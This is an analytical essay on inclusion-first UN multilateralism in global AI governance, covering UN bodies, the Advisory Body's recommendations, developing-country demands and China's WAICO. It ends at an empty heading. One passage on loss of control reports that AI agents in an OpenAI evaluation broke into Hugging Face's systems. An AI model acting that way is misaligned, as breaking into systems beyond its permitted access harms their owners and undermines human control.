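# Inclusion-First UN Multilateralism as a Position on Global AI Governance

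## The forums and terms of the debate

Global AI governance means steering artificial intelligence (AI) across borders through laws, institutions, technical standards and diplomatic custom. Inclusion-first multilateralism is one position on how to do this. Its supporters want governance to start from universal participation, help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI well, and fair access to the technology's benefits. They think this work belongs in a forum open to every state, which in practice usually means the United Nations (UN). "Inclusion-first" is a convenient label for several views, whose holders disagree with one another. A UN advisory group favours universal institutions with limited powers. Many governments of developing countries care more about technology and money, while human rights lawyers want to build on law that already binds states, and campaigners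 for digital justice ask who profits from AI and at whose expense. These groups also differ considerably on how seriously to take the prospect of an AI catastrophe.

The main opponents of inclusion-first multilateralism want to start with the few states where companies build the most powerful AI systems, and with the dangers of those systems. Much of the debate is therefore about who sits in each forum and what its texts can oblige anyone to do.

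### Universal and small-group forums

A universal forum is open to any state. The clearest example is the UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 UN members. Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter gives each member one vote, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as that of the United States.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has about as wide a membership. Any UN member state has the right to join, and Smithsonian magazine's *The U.S. Is Withdrawing From UNESCO for the Third Time* put the number of member countries at 194. The US withdrawal takes effect at the end of December 2026, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025), and will leave UNESCO without the country where OpenAI, Google and several other leading AI developers are headquartered.

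A small-group forum, which critics often call a "club", admits only selected states. The Group of Seven (G7) consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose leaders and ministers meet regularly without a founding treaty or permanent staff. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a founding treaty, a permanent staff and 38 members, most of them wealthy. Its members include Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico, but not China or India. The AI summits at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023) and in Seoul (May 2024) were even less formal. The hosts invited a limited set of governments, along with companies and researchers, to discuss the safety of the most advanced AI. China attended the Bletchley summit, which shows that small-group forums are not always limited to allies.

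The boundary between members and non-members is not always strict. Any state, including non-members of the OECD, may sign up to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A month after the OECD adopted it, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, welcomed a set of principles taken from it.

The best-known count of the countries that such forums leave out is in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. The UN convened this group of 39 experts in October 2023. For the report, the group picked seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, among them the OECD principles, a G7 ministers' statement and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and checked which states were party to each. Seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 states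 in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states.

The figure of seven means less than it seems to, because one item in the sample was a G7 statement and so no more than seven countries could have had a full score. The figure of 118 is more significant, but it measures absence from AI diplomacy outside the UN. The Advisory Body left out the UNESCO and General Assembly texts on AI, and it gave states no credit for belonging to the European Union or the African Union.

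### What each kind of text can do in law

Four kinds of text come up again and again: treaties, resolutions, recommendations and declarations.

A treaty creates legal duties only for the states that consent to it, normally by ratifying it some time after signing. The example in this field is the Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened for signature in September 2024. Its Parliamentary Assembly describes the convention as the first international treaty of its kind. Companies are not parties to treaties like this one and are affected only if a government that has joined writes the duties into its own law.

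A General Assembly resolution has more force within the UN than over states. Under the Charter, the Assembly "may make recommendations" to states, but it must refer questions of peace and security that call for action to the Security Council, where five of the fifteen members hold a veto. The Assembly can make binding decisions about the UN itself, including approving the budget, dividing the cost among members and creating new bodies.

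The resolutions use weaker verbs for governments than for the UN's own bodies. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which concerns what governments should do, mostly uses "encourages" and "calls upon". Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of two new UN bodies uses "establishes" and "decides". The Assembly can therefore appoint a panel of scientists to study AI, but it cannot order a company to let them into its laboratory. Both resolutions explicitly exclude military AI.

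A recommendation is a formal instrument that encourages states to follow certain principles without obliging them to, though it can carry other duties. UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational Scientific and Cultural Organization* (1945) requires every member to submit a recommendation to its competent national authorities within a year and to report on what it has done about it. A government that does both but does not act on the principles has still met its obligations. The OECD treats its recommendations as political commitments and expects adhering states to do their best to follow them. It can also adopt decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, but it chose a recommendation for AI.

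A declaration is a statement that governments issue together, typically at the end of a meeting, as they did at Bletchley and Seoul. It has no legal force, so a government that ignores it mainly risks embarrassment. The OECD has a category for similar texts, which it says usually set general principles or long-term goals and have "a solemn character".

| Text | Does it bind states? | AI example |
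|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Yes, those that consent to it | Council of Europe convention (2024) |
| General Assembly resolution | No, except on the UN's own bodies and budget | Resolution 79/325 (2025) |
| UNESCO recommendation | No, but members must consider it and report | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) |
| OECD recommendation | No, though adherents make a political commitment | Recommendation on AI (2019) |
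| Summit declaration | No | Bletchley Declaration (2023) |

The breadth of a forum's membership is a weak guide to how binding its texts are. The treaty in the table came from a regional organisation. UNESCO could also have drafted one, since its members can adopt conventions by a two-thirds majority, but on AI they settled for a recommendation, which needs only a simple majority. The G7 and the summits have produced statements. Anyone who favours one kind of forum because it can bind the powerful has to explain why its members have mostly chosen not to use that ability.

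### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term covers the models behind the newest paid chatbots, but not specialized tools such as spam filters. A model can stop counting as frontier AI within a year or two as more capable ones are released.

Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from such models, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. An example of misuse would be a criminal using a chatbot to help shut down the computers of a city's hospitals. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI, said science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users.

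The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The definition comes from *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's study of an incident in the summer of 2026. During an OpenAI evaluation, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel did not forecast a severe loss of control, but it also declined to take the uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable.

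Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI models. Training a frontier model takes buildings full of specialised chips. The Advisory Body wrote in 2024 that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. It added in a footnote that this figure is a proxy, because most high-performance clusters lack the kind of chip that advanced AI requires.

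Capacity-building is help with the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions that a country needs to use, develop and govern AI. Examples include a course that teaches health ministry staff how to test an X-ray-reading program before they buy it, and a shared research laboratory that costs perhaps a thousand times as much. The General Assembly's list includes seminars, training, technical assistance, joint laboratories and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owner of a technology free to refuse.

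The Global South is the usual name for developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, though some writers prefer "Global Majority". The term doesn't strictly follow geography, since it includes Bangladesh, which is north of the equator, and excludes Australia, which is south of it. There is no official list of members, but the closest equivalent is a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates jointly at the UN. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, used to negotiate on AI for this bloc. China is hard to classify because it presents itself as a developing country and speaks up for others at the UN, but is also one of the few states whose companies build AI at or near the frontier.

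### The UN's steps since 2021

The UN's work on AI has gone from ethical principles to standing bodies in about five years.

- November 2021: UNESCO's members, then 193 states, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI by acclamation.
- 21 March 2024: The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, the American-led *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which had the backing of more than 120 other states, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.
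- 1 July 2024: The Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, on capacity-building, which China had introduced, as JURIST reported in *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024).
- September 2024: The Advisory Body published its final report, with seven recommendations that included a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a global fund for AI.
- 22 September 2024: Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that forms an annex to the wider Pact for the Future, and in it they committed themselves to the panel and the dialogue.
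- 26 August 2025: With resolution 79/325 the Assembly created both bodies, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- 3 March 2026: The Scientific Panel met for the first time, in New York.
- 6 and 7 July 2026: The United Nations (2026) held the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, days after the Panel had released its preliminary report.

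New co-chairs are now preparing a second Dialogue, which the UN has set for New York in May 2027.

The Assembly adopted resolutions 78/265, 78/311 and 79/325 without a vote, though the United States had led the first and China had introduced the second. This consensus is weak evidence that states agree on what to do next, because two rivals can easily let each other's texts pass when neither text obliges them to do anything.

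On the eve of the Geneva meeting, UN News asked whether AI can benefit all of humanity safely, fairly and without catastrophic harm, in a story that Global Issues carried as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Almost everyone in the debate wants all of this, but they disagree about whether scarce time, money and political attention should go first to frontier risk, among the few states that build frontier AI, or to a system in which all states take part. A small country's foreign ministry may have only one official who follows AI, and that official cannot attend every meeting. A donor that pays for testing frontier models has less money for training regulators in Malawi, and ministers everywhere can deal with only a limited number of problems at once.

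## The Advisory Body's case for universal institutions with light powers

The fullest statement of the inclusion-first position is *Governing AI for Humanity*, by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The UN chose the body's members from more than 2,000 nominees, and they came from 33 countries, according to the press release *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). Members spoke for themselves, not their employers. They included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Jaan Tallinn, who funds research on AI catastrophe. The text records a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point.

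The Advisory Body argues that national and regional laws are necessary but not enough to govern AI, and that part of the job has to be global. AI companies use minerals and training data from all over the world and sell general-purpose systems internationally, but each government's laws apply only within its own borders. The Advisory Body adds that the leading companies often have more direct influence over how people use AI than most countries acting alone. Governments and companies have adopted hundreds of guides and principles, but compliance is mostly voluntary. The Advisory Body then gives two separate reasons why every country should take part in global governance.

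### Fairness and effectiveness

The argument from fairness is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. In the Advisory Body's view, leaving AI to a few developers and their host countries would impose the technology's effects on most people without consulting them. The group also says that access to computing power, the governance of training data, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in war matter to some regions but have received little attention in the major initiatives.

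This argument doesn't depend on results, so it would still hold if seven rich democracies could govern AI very well by themselves. It is weaker where it moves from including people to including states. The Advisory Body writes about communities that have historically had no voice, but UN seats go to governments, some of which ignore or persecute those communities. It would partly address this by also bringing campaigners, scientists and companies into the meetings.

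The argument from effectiveness is that rules with gaps in coverage will fail. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) calls this perhaps the strongest argument for wider involvement. He is a law professor in Singapore and was the Advisory Body's principal researcher, so he is well informed but not neutral.

One mechanism is a race to the bottom. Suppose twenty countries make developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release. A country outside the group can attract data centres and start-ups by requiring no tests, which puts pressure on the twenty to relax their own rules. Another is the cross-border incident. A company might train a model in one country and run it on servers in a second, and the model might cause harm in a third. None of their regulators would see the whole chain of events.

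The strength of the effectiveness argument depends on what dangerous AI costs to build. In a footnote, the Advisory Body concedes that the price of a given AI system falls over time while the price of the most advanced systems rises, and that the advanced ones are "arguably the most important to control". If only a handful of companies can afford to build them, the few states that host those companies could do much to control them without other states. But an ability confined to a few laboratories this year may run on cheap equipment almost anywhere a few years later. The argument is therefore stronger for controlling the spread of a dangerous ability than for controlling its first appearance.

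Rules can reach every country without every country having helped to write them. One of the Advisory Body's own models of success is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its standards spread far beyond the G7 because countries review one another and falling short damages a country's reputation. The Advisory Body responds that small-group texts open to latecomers, such as the OECD principles, may not gain members and legitimacy quickly enough to keep up with AI. It accepts that some selectivity made sense in the early years, so its objection to small-group forums is partly about timing.

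Chesterman worries instead about private firms, which are concentrated in a few jurisdictions and decide what to build, how fast to build it and when to release it. Giving a hundred more governments a seat does not by itself give anyone more leverage over those firms.

### Three gaps

The Advisory Body sorts the failings of current arrangements into three gaps, and it uses them to justify its proposals.

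The representation gap is the absence of whole regions from important forums on AI governance. It extends to science, because whoever funds an assessment of AI and sets its scope also influences which risks it covers.

The coordination gap is a lack of connection between existing bodies. Regional and small-group initiatives may produce incompatible rules, and standards organisations have no global mechanism for working together. The UN has the same problem internally. The group mapped 27 UN-related instruments, written for fields such as labour, trade and human rights, that may apply to AI. Of these, 23 are binding. It found another 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. Each agency also deals with its own kind of ministry (UNESCO with education, the UN's telecommunications agency with telecoms), and nobody is responsible for AI as a whole.

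The implementation gap is the difference between promises and outcomes. Governments endorse principles but have no process for following up, and many countries lack the staff, computing power and data to put those principles into practice. This gap makes the other two harder to close, since a government gains little from a seat at a forum if it has no one qualified to fill it.

### What the count of 7 and 118 measures

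The evidence for the representation gap is the Advisory Body's count, in which seven countries were party to all seven sampled initiatives and 118 to none. The full sample was:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a coalition of governments that supports AI projects (2022)
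- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement (2024)

Most of the countries in between were party to only one initiative (21 countries) or two (23).

| UN regional group | Members | Party to none | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
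| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| African | 54 | 48 | 89% |

In the African, Asia-Pacific and Latin American groups together, 117 of 141 countries were party to nothing in the sample, compared with one of 52 in the two mainly European groups. Replacing one or two items in the sample would not close that gap.

The details are less solid, because the count does not distinguish countries that could not join from those that could have joined something but did not. Some of the seven, such as the G7 and G20 texts, were closed to outsiders, while the OECD principles are open to any state.

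The treatment of regional bodies also favours Europe. The Advisory Body left out purely regional initiatives, such as those of the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, but kept the Council of Europe's drafting group, in which some non-European states took part. The Council's 46 members include Andorra and San Marino, which belong to neither the OECD nor the G20. Without the drafting group, the Western group would probably not have scored zero.

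The figure of 118 out of 193 also counts countries, not people. China, India, Indonesia and Brazil all count as involved because they are in the G20, so the excluded share of the world's population is much smaller than the excluded share of countries.

Finally, an endorsement is a weak measure of involvement. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley text but not the Seoul text six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand did the opposite. A country can also sign a declaration without influencing its wording, and then ignore it.

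The choice to leave out UN texts matters most. The General Assembly adopted its two AI resolutions of 2024 without a vote, so counting them as endorsements would cut the 118 to zero. The Advisory Body could fairly reply that this supports its case, since only the UN's texts include everyone. But people who repeat the figure tend to leave out the qualification. In its own press release, the Advisory Body dropped the words "non-United Nations" and wrote that 118 states "are missing entirely". Chesterman rounds the number down to a hundred and calls the sampled initiatives the "most important" ones rather than "prominent" ones. The count is good evidence that most developing countries were absent from AI diplomacy outside the UN up to mid-2024. It can't show that they had no part in AI diplomacy at all, or that their presence would have changed the results.

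### The seven recommendations

The Advisory Body proposed seven new bodies or arrangements, and gave none of them power over a government or a company.

1. A scientific panel of 30 to 50 experts would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and special reports when new dangers appear. It would mainly collect other people's research. Nothing in the proposed mandate would let it inspect a model or demand a company's data.
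2. A policy dialogue would meet twice a year so that governments, companies and civil society could compare rules, discuss the panel's findings and voluntarily report serious AI incidents. It could not legislate. The group called global governance of every aspect of AI "impossible and undesirable", and even suggested that a rotating, regionally balanced set of states might handle some sessions.
3. A standards exchange would keep a register of technical standards and definitions and point out what is missing. By mid-2024 the main international standards bodies had adopted 117 AI standards without agreeing on what words like "fairness" and "safety" mean. The exchange would not write standards of its own.
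4. A capacity development network would link training and research centres, ideally one or two in each region, which would share teachers, computing power and data. It would depend on what the centres were willing to share.
5. A global fund for AI would collect money and equipment to give the least-equipped countries a minimum of capacity. Contributions would be voluntary, and the fund would not guarantee anyone access to the most advanced computing.
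6. A data framework would set out common definitions, standards for recording where training data comes from, and model contracts for sharing it. It would also promote data trusts, in which trustees control access to pooled data on terms set by the data's owners. It would create no new legal rights over data, and its products need not be binding.
7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat would provide staff support for the other six and advise the Secretary-General. It could coordinate the UN's agencies but not give them orders.

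### Why the members chose light bodies

The group had considered something stronger. Its interim report of December 2023 ranked seven possible functions of global AI governance from soft to hard. Building scientific consensus was at the soft end, and peer review was near the hard end, followed by compliance and accountability. The group's terms of reference also invited detailed recommendations on a new international agency.

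The Advisory Body gave several reasons for recommending light powers. States would have to agree on treaty obligations before anyone could monitor or enforce them. Some of the people it consulted wanted an institution with "muscle and teeth", but the group judged that nobody had yet made the case for one and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also acknowledged the UN's shortcomings and wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year. Finally, it expected technical breakthroughs, which a small office could adjust to more easily than a large agency. It did not rule out an agency if the risks grew.

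The political judgement was sound for 2024. Chesterman writes that when the UN discussed the matter that September, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. The United States, which hosts most of the leading laboratories, has not become more receptive since. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", as reported in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

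But light powers are hard to reconcile with the argument from effectiveness. A government that profits from lax rules can attend every session of a dialogue and still keep those rules. The best defence of light powers is that broad, shallow commitments can deepen over time. Chesterman notes that human rights norms grew in the twentieth century partly because states began with commitments that had wide participation but imposed modest obligations. He also notes that this takes time, which people facing a fast-moving technology may not have.

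The Advisory Body also had options besides light bodies and an enforcement agency. Countries can review one another's conduct without a treaty, as they do on money laundering, and the Advisory Body wrote that peer pressure can encourage accountability. Yet none of its seven recommendations includes a formal peer review. This omission weakens the case that its proposals would be effective more than the lack of an enforcement agency does, because peer review was easier to set up and had a working precedent.

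The fairness argument is more compatible with light bodies, because a universal dialogue gives every government a voice in the discussion. But the decisions that prompted the complaint about unfairness are still made elsewhere.

### What governments did with the recommendations

In the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, Secretary-General António Guterres fully supported all seven recommendations. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments' first response, came three days after the advisory body's report. It accepted the panel and the dialogue, but none of the other five recommendations as the body had designed them.

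The UN General Assembly created a 40-member panel, close in size to the original plan. Members serve three-year terms and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Governments asked for less output than originally planned, with one summary report a year and no quarterly digests. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that the scientists may describe problems and options but not tell governments what to do. The panel may still write thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary, and these can partly replace the special reports on new risks.

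The dialogue changed more. It meets once a year instead of twice, for at most two days, and the resolution leaves out the proposal that states use it to report serious AI incidents. That proposal was one of the few features aimed directly at the cross-border problem in the effectiveness argument. Both bodies must get their staff support from the UN's existing resources, supplemented by voluntary contributions, and the Assembly may reconsider their terms when it reviews the Compact in its eighty-second session. Governments kept some ambition for the dialogue's second meeting, whose co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" on priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) treats this as the next test of the process.

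Governments broadened the idea of an AI office and asked the Secretary-General to propose an office for digital coordination in general, built on the staff and budget of his existing technology envoy. The UN now has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the menu on its *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* page lists the panel and the dialogue next to work on digital public infrastructure.

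The Advisory Body had suggested that the UN's trade law commission start work on the data framework. In the United Nations compact, governments instead asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data governance as a whole, of which AI training data is only one part. The group may recommend principles and consider how to share the benefits of data.

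Governments called on the standards organisations to collaborate instead of creating a standards exchange. Rather than set up a capacity network, they encouraged partnerships and promised to use existing UN mechanisms. They asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the idea of a global fund into account. The network and the fund had the most to offer poorer countries, but the negotiations produced no institution or budget for either.

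## The case made by developing-country governments

Most governments of developing countries share the Advisory Body's preference for the UN, but they want more from it than a place in the discussion. At the first Global Dialogue, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 (G77), the UN bloc of 134 developing countries, and called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". In that speech, *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the bloc proposed judging the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, finance and technology. This position rests on the claims that exclusion from AI's benefits is a grave harm in itself and that the countries that produce AI will tend to write rules that protect producers.

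### Exclusion as a harm

The first claim is about what AI could do for people who have very little. A district hospital without a radiologist could use a program to read chest X-rays, and a farmer could get advice in a language no agronomist publishes in. If such tools work, people who can't get them will go on dying of treatable diseases and losing crops. Across millions of households, these losses could add up to a catastrophe, though they never look like one because they fall on one household at a time.

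When China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, introduced resolution 78/311, he said that most people, especially in developing countries, had not yet had real access to AI or benefited from it, according to China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024). In the resolution, the UN General Assembly described eradicating poverty as the greatest global challenge for sustainable development.

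Exclusion can also reinforce itself. Companies with a lot of compute attract researchers and customers, whose work and money go into the next model. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the Scientific Panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. Only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026). A country that starts this far behind will probably have to buy its AI from abroad. Foreign suppliers may have trained that AI on the buyer's own national data, according to the *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) by the South Centre, a Geneva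 policy organisation set up by developing countries.

Nobody has measured how large the harm is. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which ministers adopted in Accra, concedes that the effects of AI on jobs and well-being in Africa are not well understood. Many of the gaps on the G77's own list, including energy, connectivity and public institutions, are not specific to AI, so some countries might save more lives by building a power line than by building a data centre.

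The claim also covers both being unable to use AI and being unable to build or change it. Cheap foreign products could make up for the first loss but not the second. The G77 replies that the next divide will be about the capacity to shape the technology, and recent events support this view. Tanner and colleagues report that many of Washington's technology partners want assurances about access to American frontier models because the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. A health ministry that had built its services on such a model would have had no say in that decision.

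### Rules that protect producers

The second claim can hold even if everyone acts in good faith. A rule that calls for audits, documentation and legal advice costs a start-up in Nairobi a much larger share of its income than it costs Google. Technical standards take years of meetings, and large companies can spare engineers to attend them. Those engineers naturally propose methods that suit the products they already know.

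In their 2025 statement on AI governance, the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, warned against letting standard-setting become a barrier to market entry for smaller companies and developing economies. The G77 made a similar point in a speech on 13 May 2026, during the preparations for the Dialogue, when it objected to standards that many countries "may lack the capacity to implement".

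The "Brussels Effect", by which European Union regulation spreads to other countries, is the best-known example of exported rules, and it fits the claim only partly. Okolo and Raji describe the effect and cite critics who think the results suit neither the norms nor the enforcement capacity of poorer states. That is a disadvantage of being absent when others write the rules. But the EU builds little frontier AI, and its AI Act imposes duties on the American companies that do. Its influence comes mainly from the size of its market.

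The United States, the largest producer of AI, has written few rules for its own companies, and such light regulation may protect producers better than any standard. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

The claim is stronger when it concerns access, because governments of countries that make advanced chips and models can decide who gets them. On 8 May the G77 said that measures restricting technology flows could widen the AI divide. It named no country, but American export controls on chips are the obvious example.

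### What the texts ask for

India provided another forum for these demands in February 2026, when it hosted the AI Impact Summit. It was the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi Declaration and the names of the governments that endorsed it.

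| Text | Main requests | Severe risk | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/311 (2024) | Finance, training, joint laboratories, technology transfer on agreed terms | "Potential risks and challenges", in general terms | Help should follow each country's needs and policies |
| African Union strategy (2024) | Compute, data, skills, a regional fund, a larger part in global forums | Attacks on infrastructure, military escalation, "existential risks" | African investment should come first, to secure "sovereign AI capabilities" |
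| BRICS statement (2025) | Access to AI and its critical components, finance, open-source models, fair standards | Cyberattacks and other misuse, plus a paragraph on artificial general intelligence | Every country may set its own rules and seek technological autonomy |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Affordable access, open-source applications, shared tools and training | "Potential security aspects" | Cooperation should respect national sovereignty |
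| G77 speeches (2026) | Predictable finance, cheap technology transfer, compute, models, a voice in standard-setting | "Systemic risks", with bias and exclusion as examples | Governments decide and keep their "policy space" |

The G77 asks for more in its own statements than it gets in texts that richer states must also accept. On 13 May it asked for technology transfer "on concessional and preferential terms", meaning better terms than the market offers. Resolution 78/311, which richer states also had to accept, leaves the terms to the buyer and seller.

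The bloc also softened its request for money. In April the G77 complained that the plan for the Dialogue left out the proposed Global Fund for AI. In July it asked governments to put "innovative voluntary financing options" into practice and did not mention the fund by name. None of the five texts obliges anyone to pay, which makes them weaker than the benefit-sharing rules in some environmental and health treaties.

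The New Delhi Declaration has the backing of both the United States and China, and it requires the least of its signatories. Every initiative it notes is voluntary or collaborative. The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that critics found it too generic to protect the public. The number of endorsing countries rose from 86 at the summit's close to 90 on the ministry's list, which includes all 27 members of the European Union but only 12 of the 54 African members of the UN, with Nigeria and South Africa among those missing. Holding the summit in India clearly changed its agenda but had less effect on who signed.

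Open models appeal to developing-country governments because a country can run and adapt them without the developer's continuing permission. BRICS leaders encouraged open-source development without warning about its dangers. In resolution 78/311, the UN General Assembly mentioned potential risks as well as benefits and asked governments to weigh both.

The African Union's strategy goes furthest on severe risk. Its main list of dangers covers environmental damage, bias, job losses and threats to African culture, but a later chapter adds security threats taken from a British government paper on generative AI, including physical danger as AI enters critical infrastructure and military systems. The chapter also describes how AI could escalate a conflict. If one side's system wrongly predicts an attack, that side raises its defences and the other responds in kind, which then appears in the first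 system's data as confirmation of the prediction. The strategy proposes a regional ethics board to review plans for new large-scale AI systems, and asks the African Union Commission to lead the continent's part in debates on "existential risks". These passages show that concern about catastrophe extends beyond rich countries. But they do not rank such risks against development, and when the UN consulted widely before the Dialogue, governments as a group put capacity-building first.

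BRICS leaders asked for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. They worried that a few actors might control it and make other countries dependent on them. They wrote nothing about it escaping human control, although they called for humans to keep ultimate authority over AI. The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the word "risk". *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism (2026)* describes the summit as a decisive move away from theoretical hazards and towards spreading AI's benefits.

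Sovereignty in these texts can mean either capability or freedom from outside rules. The African Union wants capability, with AI on the continent relying mainly on African public and private investment, because a country that depends on outsiders for data centres and models has little control over how it uses AI. Freedom from outside rules is what the G77 means by policy space. Both kinds of sovereignty can conflict with the demand for stronger global governance. The G77 says that voluntary approaches alone are not enough for systemic risks, but it also wants each government to keep its freedom to choose. Binding rules on AI companies would have to limit that freedom, at least for the states where those companies operate.

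### China's part and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China supports the G77's statements, and its ambassador in Geneva spoke on closing AI divides at the first Dialogue, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). China also holds the second-largest share of AI computing power. If producers tend to write rules that suit them, developing countries have reason to examine Chinese proposals as carefully as American ones.

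The most ambitious proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang put forward in July 2025 together with a thirteen-point plan for global AI governance (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and ten African countries (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*).

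Eight more governments, among them Vietnam, Tanzania and Dominica, signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

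Supporters can point to a fairly practical mandate. India's World describes a body with a council and a secretariat that will work on capacity-building, technical standards, open-source AI and coordination with the UN. At the Shanghai conference that followed the signing, President Xi Jinping offered Global South countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered to help 30 countries with a weather-warning system. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service reports these offers in *Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative*, and Ukraine's government has little reason to flatter an organisation that Russia helped to found.

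The training offer is modest, since a thousand places a year would come to about seven for each G77 country. Chinese companies may have helped more by releasing open models. Participants in a dialogue summarised by Tanner and colleagues considered these releases a larger contribution than China's diplomatic commitments.

A less friendly reading is that China wants influence over how other countries build and govern AI. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) links WAICO to Beijing's ambition to lead on global standards and infrastructure. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, a collection from CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, researchers describe an attempt to make an alternative to rights-based governance seem normal, though they say it has so far been more aspirational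 than effective. The collection also includes the view that it may be a mistake to treat WAICO mainly as a body for setting norms.

WAICO's position outside the UN is the strongest evidence for this reading. In early July 2025 China and the other BRICS leaders wrote that governments must avoid duplication in global AI governance "at all costs" and put the UN at its centre. Later that month China proposed a separate organisation. China can answer that WAICO's founding agreement upholds the purposes of the UN Charter, and that Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. His presence helped WAICO's standing but did not bring it under the UN's control. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that in Shanghai he also promoted the UN's own network for AI capacity-building, for which more than 20 countries, including China, had already nominated centres.

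The two readings can both be true, since governments often gain influence by providing something useful. Some of the criticism is careless. Participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised called WAICO an exercise in optics with few African members, although a third of the original signatories were African. A better test will be who controls its council, budget and standards work. WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after the first 37 countries signed, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

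### Pax Silica

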